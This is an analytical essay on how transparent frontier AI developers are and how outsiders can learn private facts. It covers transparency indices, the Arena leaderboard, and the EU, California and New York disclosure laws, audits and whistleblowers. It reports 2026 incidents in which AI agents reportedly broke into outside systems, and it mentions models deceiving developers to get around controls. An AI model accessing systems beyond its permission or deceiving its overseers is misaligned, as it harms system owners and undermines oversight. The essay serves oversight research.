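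Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it reported using 7.38 million H100 chip-hours, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial loss of information, but the new figure is more useful for estimating compute because chip-hours already include the length of the run. At 35 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 7.38 million H100-hours amount to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

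### The least disclosed topics

The 2025 results by topic show what the leading developers withhold. Each figure is the percentage of available points.

| Topic | All 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of training data | 15 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| How people use the model | 25 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Training compute | 26 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 0 |
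| Impact (who uses the model and for what) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 14 | 14 |
| Risks | 32 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Capabilities | 40 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Acceptable-use policy | 69 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) names training data, training compute, usage and social impact as the four topics on which the whole industry is opaque. Outsiders can't work out most of this by testing a released model. Companies are much more open about their rules for users, which they have to publish if they want people to follow them.

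Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for their final training run. IBM also put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run, but that model is very small by frontier standards. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that Epoch AI thinks used the most compute.

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only four published risk evaluations when they released the model. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much the overlap inflated the scores.

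A different set of questions can produce a very different ranking. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models and put xAI among the best at about 80 per cent, although xAI had tied for last place in Stanford's index. The Atlas covered a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 instead of Grok 3, and gave 45 per cent of its weight to safety evaluation and critical risks. It found the largest gaps in what companies say about deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety. For planners who want to know about training runs, the answers on compute are more useful than the total score in either study.

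### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies can also mislead outsiders by publishing only their best results, even when those results are accurate. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method similar to the one used for chess ratings turns these votes into a score for each model.

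Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million of these contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to identify unreleased models that companies were testing anonymously. They found ten from Google, and 27 from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's leaderboard for image models. A company could test many versions, keep the results private and publish a score only for the version it released.

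If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, the expected result rises even if the versions are all equally good. If random error gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two will be about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20. The effect is proportional to the standard deviation.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so neither pair shows a clear difference in quality. But a company that can choose which score to publish can still gain several places by publishing the higher one.

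The study's simulated gains are less reliable. The text puts the gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points in one place, and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink to zero as people voted on the released model. It added that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

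Arena is right that new votes remove a gain due to luck, but they don't remove a gain due to real differences between versions. A company that tests 27 versions can find the one that Arena's voters like best. Arena sees that as a benefit because it thinks a benchmark should help people find good models. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the reply avoided the main problem, which was that companies still had a reason to game the leaderboard and the public never saw the scores they withheld. This seems the more important objection for someone tracking AI progress, because a top score means less if nobody knows how many attempts it took.

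Sometimes the score came from a different model than the one people could use. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version.

The study also has weaknesses. Several of its authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Two of the authors also worked on Stanford's index, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

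The paper also measured what companies might gain from the data they collect on the site. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live site. Still, it suggests that training aimed at one kind of test can greatly improve a model's results on that test.

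Arena has since made some changes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 stated that companies could test several unreleased versions. It also committed LMArena to publishing a list of retired models and to marking the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, added that a company could not stop a test of a public model once it had begun. A company that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

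The researchers' two main proposals were to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The 2026 policy does neither. A company can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena still shares that model's results only with the company. The ranking of a public model is probably more accurate than it was in early 2025, but readers still don't know how many versions the company chose it from.

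### Late, missing and thinner documents

System cards and technical reports have similar gaps. Stanford HAI reports that Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Late documents are still useful for reconstructing a trend, but not for decisions a government has to make before a model is released.

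Other documents became less detailed. In 2024 OpenAI could cite a passage in its GPT-4 system card explaining how staff and software detected misuse, warned users and banned some of them. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the card for o3, a later OpenAI model. The whole card wasn't necessarily worse, since OpenAI scored well on risks and safeguards that year. But according to the index, six companies, including Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the basic model information it covered, such as size and architecture. Counting published system cards wouldn't show how much companies disclose.

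By 2026, the strongest model often wasn't the one with the latest model card. Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview without releasing the model publicly, but OpenAI kept its tests of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra private. A company that reports on models only when it releases them won't report on those it considers too risky to release.

Companies and testers also change what they measure. Anthropic's best-known figure for automation measured merged code in June 2026 but research that Claude "leads" in September, so nobody can combine the two into one trend. Such changes do much less harm if the company or tester explains them. In autumn 2026, Arena redefined its score for how reliably AI agents use the command line and explained the change in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which warned that many models had changed position. It also said Arena would publish recalculated scores, which would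 let readers compare results from before and after the change.

### How long the 2026 incidents stayed private

Four sets of incidents in 2026, in which AI models or agents got into real computer systems, show how long it can take outsiders to learn about such incidents. Some dates include only the month, so the delays are given as ranges.

| Incident | When it happened | First disclosure | Who disclosed it first | Delay |
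|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 days from the start |
| OpenAI agents, Medicare portal | June | 10 September, to the government | OpenAI | 72–101 days |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google | May | Confirmed in September | The press | Three to five months until Google confirmed it |

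Hugging Face, the victim, made the only disclosure within a week, announcing the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It published that report 37 days later, on 26 August, alongside separate reports by METR and the safety organisation Redwood.

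OpenAI learned in August that its agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. It told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Later that month, the Associated Press reported OpenAI's public disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites.

Anthropic was the first to disclose its own three breaches, which happened during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Google confirmed its incident only after journalists reported it.

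### Concealment, ignorance, security or ordinary delay

Such delays could have several explanations, and the dates help to tell them apart. Most of the delay comes before the company discovers the incident if it simply didn't know about it, and after the discovery if it is hiding it.

Suppose the access in the Medicare case happened in mid-June and OpenAI discovered it in mid-August. OpenAI would then have taken about 61 days to discover the access and another 26 to report it to the government. Most of that delay was probably because OpenAI didn't know about the access. Not knowing also explains why OpenAI didn't disclose the Hugging Face attack first. Even a completely honest company may therefore be unable to warn anyone in time.

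Security is a good reason to keep technical details from the public until someone has fixed the weakness, but a poor reason to keep the incident from the system's owner, who needs to know in order to fix it. The 10 to 40 days OpenAI took to tell the government therefore need another explanation. A company might reasonably take ten days to check its logs and confirm what happened. Forty would be much harder to excuse, though we can't tell from the dates whether OpenAI was investigating or hoping to avoid a scandal.

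Google's case fits concealment better, since a company that wanted to hide an incident would confirm it only when it had to. But journalists can also publish before a company has finished its investigation. The argument for concealment would be much stronger if Google had known since May than if it had found out in September.

Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI's incident may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records and discover some of the breaches. Anthropic may also have judged that admitting a breach would do less damage once OpenAI was in the same position.

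Missing facts about training are easier to explain. Developers know roughly how much compute they used, and Wan and colleagues would have given them credit for honestly stating that another company held the information. The figures for most closed models never appear, so ordinary delay doesn't explain their absence.

Google says it withholds FLOP counts partly for security, because combined with other facts they could help rivals and attackers reconstruct its methods. That is plausible for a detailed description of a model, but less so for a rough FLOP total published on its own. Google and Anthropic have both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn a point for it, so they evidently think some facts about security are safe to publish.

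Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 questions: the information was proprietary, and secrecy protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. This may be true of all 27, but readers can't infer anything about a particular fact from a reason given for so many different ones. Disclosing training data also risks lawsuits, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Anthropic is therefore most likely withholding information about training deliberately, for commercial and legal reasons that would apply even if the hidden facts were not scandalous.

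Developers sometimes publish findings that hurt them. Anthropic's account of its three breaches is one of the best examples, because no victim or journalist had revealed them first. Its report on the faulty training environments was also damaging and mostly voluntary. OpenAI's work with METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of openness, since the attack was already public. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card addendum on sensitive conversations is a better example. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI disclosed significantly more than Anthropic about its models' effects on mental health, a topic that none of their 100 questions covered.

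These cases are evidence that companies sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. But outsiders are most likely to know about cases like these, and nobody can count the damaging findings that companies kept private.

### Which indicators have lost and gained information

Of the indicators, developers' own figures for training compute and data have lost the most information. AI21 Labs, for example, withdrew figures, while the frontier developers had less to withdraw because they already disclosed so little. Observers now have to rely mostly on outside estimates based on chips and power. Leaderboard ranks have also lost information, as companies have learned to test many versions of a model and choose one. Arena's changes restored some of that information.

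Financial evidence has improved because Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders audited figures for costs they had previously pieced together from suppliers and leaks. Measures of AI research automation have also improved, as companies published almost nothing comparable before 2026, but the companies still choose the definitions and do most of the measuring.

Reports of incidents have become more detailed, and outside investigators have contributed to some of them. But long delays in reporting make a recent lack of reports weak evidence that no incidents occurred. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a company's models broke into an outside system during the past month. If such incidents take at least two months to become public, a month without reports should not change that estimate. The planner can begin to lower it only after enough time has passed for someone to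 discover and report a break-in.

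## Making private facts observable by law, audit and testimony

A legal deadline can make a company report an incident sooner, but only once the company knows about it. Auditors can find facts that no law requires companies to publish, and employees sometimes reveal facts that neither laws nor audits would have uncovered. In each case, the people who learn the fact may not be the ones who want to use it as an indicator.

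### What the laws require

The United States briefly had the rule that could have given the earliest warning. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones. Belfield, writing in September 2024, lists three further duties: to report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, to describe security measures, and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which he could do without Congress, and any planner relying on those reports lost them.

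The EU's AI Act has the closest surviving equivalent. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the compute it used and provide the documents on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, having independent experts test a model, and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

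The Commission can therefore obtain figures that outsiders have to estimate. Chan and colleagues note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. The public gets a summary of each model's training data and a list of the models the EU considers to pose systemic risk. At the prices used earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million, so people would already expect a frontier model to be on that list. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and one of its recitals excludes some models that companies use only for internal processes.

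California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes more information public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts its public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card.

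The requirement makes late system cards riskier for companies, but it applies only when a company gives a model to others. OpenAI did not have to publish such a report on GPT-6.1 Astra because it dropped the release.

SB 53's threshold leaves a larger gap, because the law counts a model as "frontier" only above 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 stayed below that level. It publishes system cards anyway, but apparently the law would not have required them for those models. Nesov's estimate of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 models is well above the EU's threshold but below California's. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

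The duties start when a developer begins training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, so a large company that publishes its first framework might have started such a run. This is weak evidence, since companies also publish frameworks voluntarily.

### Incidents and internal use

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the earlier example based on the Medicare portal, OpenAI took 61 days to discover its agents' access and 26 more to tell the government. A 15-day limit would have cut the total delay from 87 days to 76.

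However, the law might not have covered that incident. Most of its definition requires death, injury or catastrophic damage (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in losses). The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies may therefore legally keep private many of the incidents that would help a forecaster.

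SB 53 also covers models that companies use internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they give the office in writing. Only officials with a specific need may read the summaries, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them. From January 2027 the office must publish anonymised information about incidents each year, but it doesn't have to do the same for the internal-use summaries.

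Late changes to the bill took internal-use assessments out of the public disclosures and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described a version that required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

Anthropic spent about $2 million an hour on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about half an hour of that spending. The law may still make companies' statements more informative, because it forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that lies about its tests now risks a lawsuit by the state's attorney general as well as bad press.

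New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a deadline that would have cut the 87 days in the example to 64.

New York also changed its bill late. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill would have let the attorney general read companies' unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, companies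 send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can also make rules. This could matter more than the shorter deadline, because a regulator with broad rulemaking power might be able to specify what companies must reveal about internal deployments, which California's law leaves open.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for the audits that California dropped, with annual independent ones from 2028.

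| Duty, and its state in December 2026 | Private fact it reaches | Who sees it | How soon | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification above 10^25 FLOP (in force) | That a run has passed or will pass the threshold | The Commission; the public sees a list of models | Two weeks | The size of the run, from the public |
| EU documents and evaluations (in force, with fines since August 2026) | Training compute, test results, the model itself | The Commission and its experts | When the Commission asks | Most of it, from the public |
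| California frameworks and transparency reports (in force) | How a company assesses catastrophic risk, and what it found | The public | By release | Redacted details, unreleased models |
| California incident reports (in force) | Severe harm, or deception of the developer | State officials; the public gets yearly summaries from 2027 | 15 days after discovery | Lesser incidents, company names |
| California internal-use summaries (in force) | Catastrophic risk from models used internally | A few state officials | Three months, or the company's own schedule | All of it, from the public |
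| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as California | The public and a new state office | 72 hours for incidents | Much the same as California |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | What an independent audit finds | The auditor first | Yearly | Changes between audits |
| US executive order (revoked January 2025) | Current and planned runs above 10^26 FLOP | The federal government | Before or during the run | All of it, from the public |

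The state laws may not last in their present form. The National Law Review notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both states also allow federal rules to replace their own incident reporting. In New York, the new office can approve federal standards as an alternative, according to Davis Polk. That would spare companies from reporting twice, but planners would have to find out whether the federal agency publishes anything.

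### What an audit could find

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The table shows whether a company could hide a training run at each level.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Would it detect a hidden run? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | No | $300,000–$600,000 |
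| 2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records, samples of training logs, unredacted safety documents, staff in several departments | No | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Any model, system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Yes, if the run is large and the compute records are good | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves, sites visited at short notice | Yes, even if it is fairly small | Several million dollars a year |

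At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At level 2, they rely on evidence they gather themselves and could discover that a company published only its favourable test results, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They thought in January 2026 that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

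Level 2 might already be very useful to a planner. Compute allocation records could show the ratio of internal to customer use, which outsiders can't calculate. But the auditor would have to publish the ratio, or at least say whether it had risen.

An accurate audit can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may have one low-risk public model and several riskier internal ones, so a favorable audit of the public model is weak evidence about the company as a whole. The public system can also change after the audit if the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change.

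They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. This would partly restore unravelling, which fails when outsiders can't tell what a company knows, because an auditor who has seen the list of a company's tests knows that a result exists even if the company withholds it.

Belfield describes a way to look for undeclared training without learning what the chips are computing. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. If a hidden run occupied a tenth of a company's chips and always made them miss the deadline, challenging 50 chips would catch at least one 99.5 per cent of the time. If it occupied a hundredth, the chance would be about 40 per cent. The method works only on chips the auditor knows about.

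Several of the people behind the four-level proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could be paid to do these audits. That is a reason to check their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain. It gives little reason to doubt their account of what each level would miss, because admitting that the cheaper audits can't detect fraud would hardly help sell them.

### What outside evaluators have done so far

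Most work to date has been at the first level. METR went further in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe the result as the first assessment of internal-deployment risk to compare companies. It matters for signposts because METR examined all four companies itself, so differences in how they define their terms were less likely to distort the comparison.

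The technology for giving auditors access without exposing secrets is less advanced. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator and a developer work together inside a protected part of a chip without having to reveal their material to each other. Brundage and colleagues say the trials have covered only small systems that weren't in production.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. These evaluators could see an unreleased model while staff were still using it, months before most audits or system cards. The contract would determine what the public learned. For example, METR published its estimate of the speed-up from its October investigation at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

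The pledges are easier to judge if someone decides beforehand what counts as keeping them. A company could name its evaluators, publish their terms, and let them report a disagreement without its approval. Evaluators provide much weaker evidence if the company can dismiss them for an unwelcome finding, even if it never censors the finding.

The White House accord of the same month is voluntary, so no court can make a company keep it. By itself it doesn't reveal any private fact. It would become useful if companies published the conclusions of the outside assessments it promises, along with how much access the assessors had.

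### Reports on internal use and industry totals

Charnock and colleagues would extend their 90-day schedule for test scores to reports on internal use as a whole, with an extra report whenever that use changed significantly. They prefer a regular standalone report to a section in a system card because a system card appears only with a release, and a company could use AI for its own research for months before releasing it.

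They give priority to four questions that they think companies could answer at little cost or risk:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

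The second answer would help with the problem of dating progress from public releases. The fourth would be a direct sign of automation, though a falling share could mean either that AI had become more reliable or that staff were overwhelmed. The short list covers the easiest disclosures to obtain, but it omits one of the most useful, the share of internal computing that goes to these models. Charnock and colleagues consider that share commercially sensitive.

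Such a report would be hard to check. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since the written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and this fear would be strongest when automation was advancing fastest.

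Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report their most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could then perhaps release industry totals. They suggest this approach for data on the distribution of compute, compute's share of research spending, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research.

An industry total protects individual companies, but it can hide a large change at one of them. Suppose four companies of equal size each devote 20 per cent of their compute to internal AI work. The industry figure would rise to 30 per cent if all four raised their share to 30 per cent, or if one raised its share to 60 per cent and the others stayed where they were. A takeoff that began in a single company would therefore look like a modest change across the industry. Publishing the highest value without naming the company would solve this, although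 rivals might guess whose it was.

Totals protect each company's figure less when few companies report, because each can subtract its own. With two companies, each would learn the other's exact figure, while with four, each would learn only the sum of the other three.

### What employees can reveal

Employees can report facts that no law covers and no auditor thought to ask about. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had pressed departing staff, who risked losing their vested shares, to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to drop such agreements, set up anonymous ways to raise concerns, and not punish people who went public after other channels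 had failed.

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop a "covered employee" from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

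The new protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, and it applies only to the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from it. An engineer who schedules training runs, or an accountant who sees the chip bills, might know more about a secret run but wouldn't normally qualify. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but training a very large model in secret isn't necessarily illegal.

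An employee's account of what they saw is usually better evidence than their predictions. Leike's statement that his OpenAI team was short of compute concerned something he knew as its co-leader. When a departing researcher gives up valuable shares to warn that AI could end in disaster, the sacrifice suggests that the researcher is sincere, but the warning may rest on the same public evidence that everyone else has. Planners should ask what the person could have observed that outsiders couldn't.

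Agreement between witnesses also needs checking. Fortune's unnamed sources supported Leike's account, but if they were on the same team, they may have been describing the same refused requests. Someone from the group that allocated the chips would have been a more independent witness and could have said whether other teams were short of chips too. People who leave unhappy are more likely to speak than those who stay, and staff who hold shares have a financial reason to keep quiet.

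Outsiders can infer something from the absence of leaks only if enough people would know the secret. If 100 employees know a fact and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If ten know it, the chance is about 10 per cent. A large training run needs many people, so it would be harder to keep secret than a decision by a few executives to let AI choose the next experiments.

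### Secrecy, cost and narrower tests

Companies object that these measures could expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues offer a good solution for audits, which is to have AI auditors work on company premises under strict contracts, like the small, isolated teams that read each other's secrets when companies consider a merger. An auditor who serves several rivals could still carry ideas between them, so the contracts would have to cover that risk. For public documents, SB 53 allows redactions but generally requires the developer to describe and justify them and to keep the unredacted original for five years. A redaction can still help a forecaster because it shows that the company has the information.

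The security objection is stronger for some facts than for others. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between how a company trains a model to behave, which it can usually describe safely, and details of the monitors that catch misbehaviour, which are riskier to publish. Confidential reports reduce that risk, but a government office that holds several companies' reports is an attractive target for spies. Keeping everything inside the company isn't safe either, since at least two frontier companies have already had research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

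Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. Even at $5 million a year, a high-level audit would cost less than three hours of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in early 2026. The same audit would be a serious burden for a small company, which is why SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Charnock and colleagues expect internal-use reports to cost little once a company has a process for producing them, but they did not estimate the staff time. A shortage of skilled auditors may be a bigger constraint than money.

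A more serious worry is that companies will test only what the law makes them report. California law requires companies to summarise "any" assessment of internal risk, so a company that assesses less has less to summarise. The state also fines companies that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. Charnock and colleagues mention METR's related concern that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining themselves closely. Any fixed list of tests would also become less informative over time as companies optimised for it, an example of Goodhart's law.

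Auditors could limit this by choosing some of the tests themselves and keeping them secret from the company. Brundage and colleagues propose test environments that the company can neither watch nor influence. US laws now in force don't require such tests. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it uses outside evaluators, but a developer could presumably comply by saying that it uses them very little.

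The remaining objection is that the most useful facts will reach officials but not the public. The usual reply is that officials are the ones who have to act, and that companies will say more in private. That is fair if the officials have the staff to read the reports and the authority to respond. But if no one outside the agency can check a confidential summary, the public has to trust the agency as well as the company. Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify", and saw public information as one means of verification, alongside whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

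Outsiders can still watch what the agency does. If the office that receives internal-use summaries suddenly hired many more specialists or asked for emergency powers, it might have read something alarming, or it might have received a bigger budget. Planners could tell these explanations apart more easily if the office published how many summaries it had received, how many had led to questions, and how often a company had changed its reporting schedule. These figures would not reveal trade secrets.
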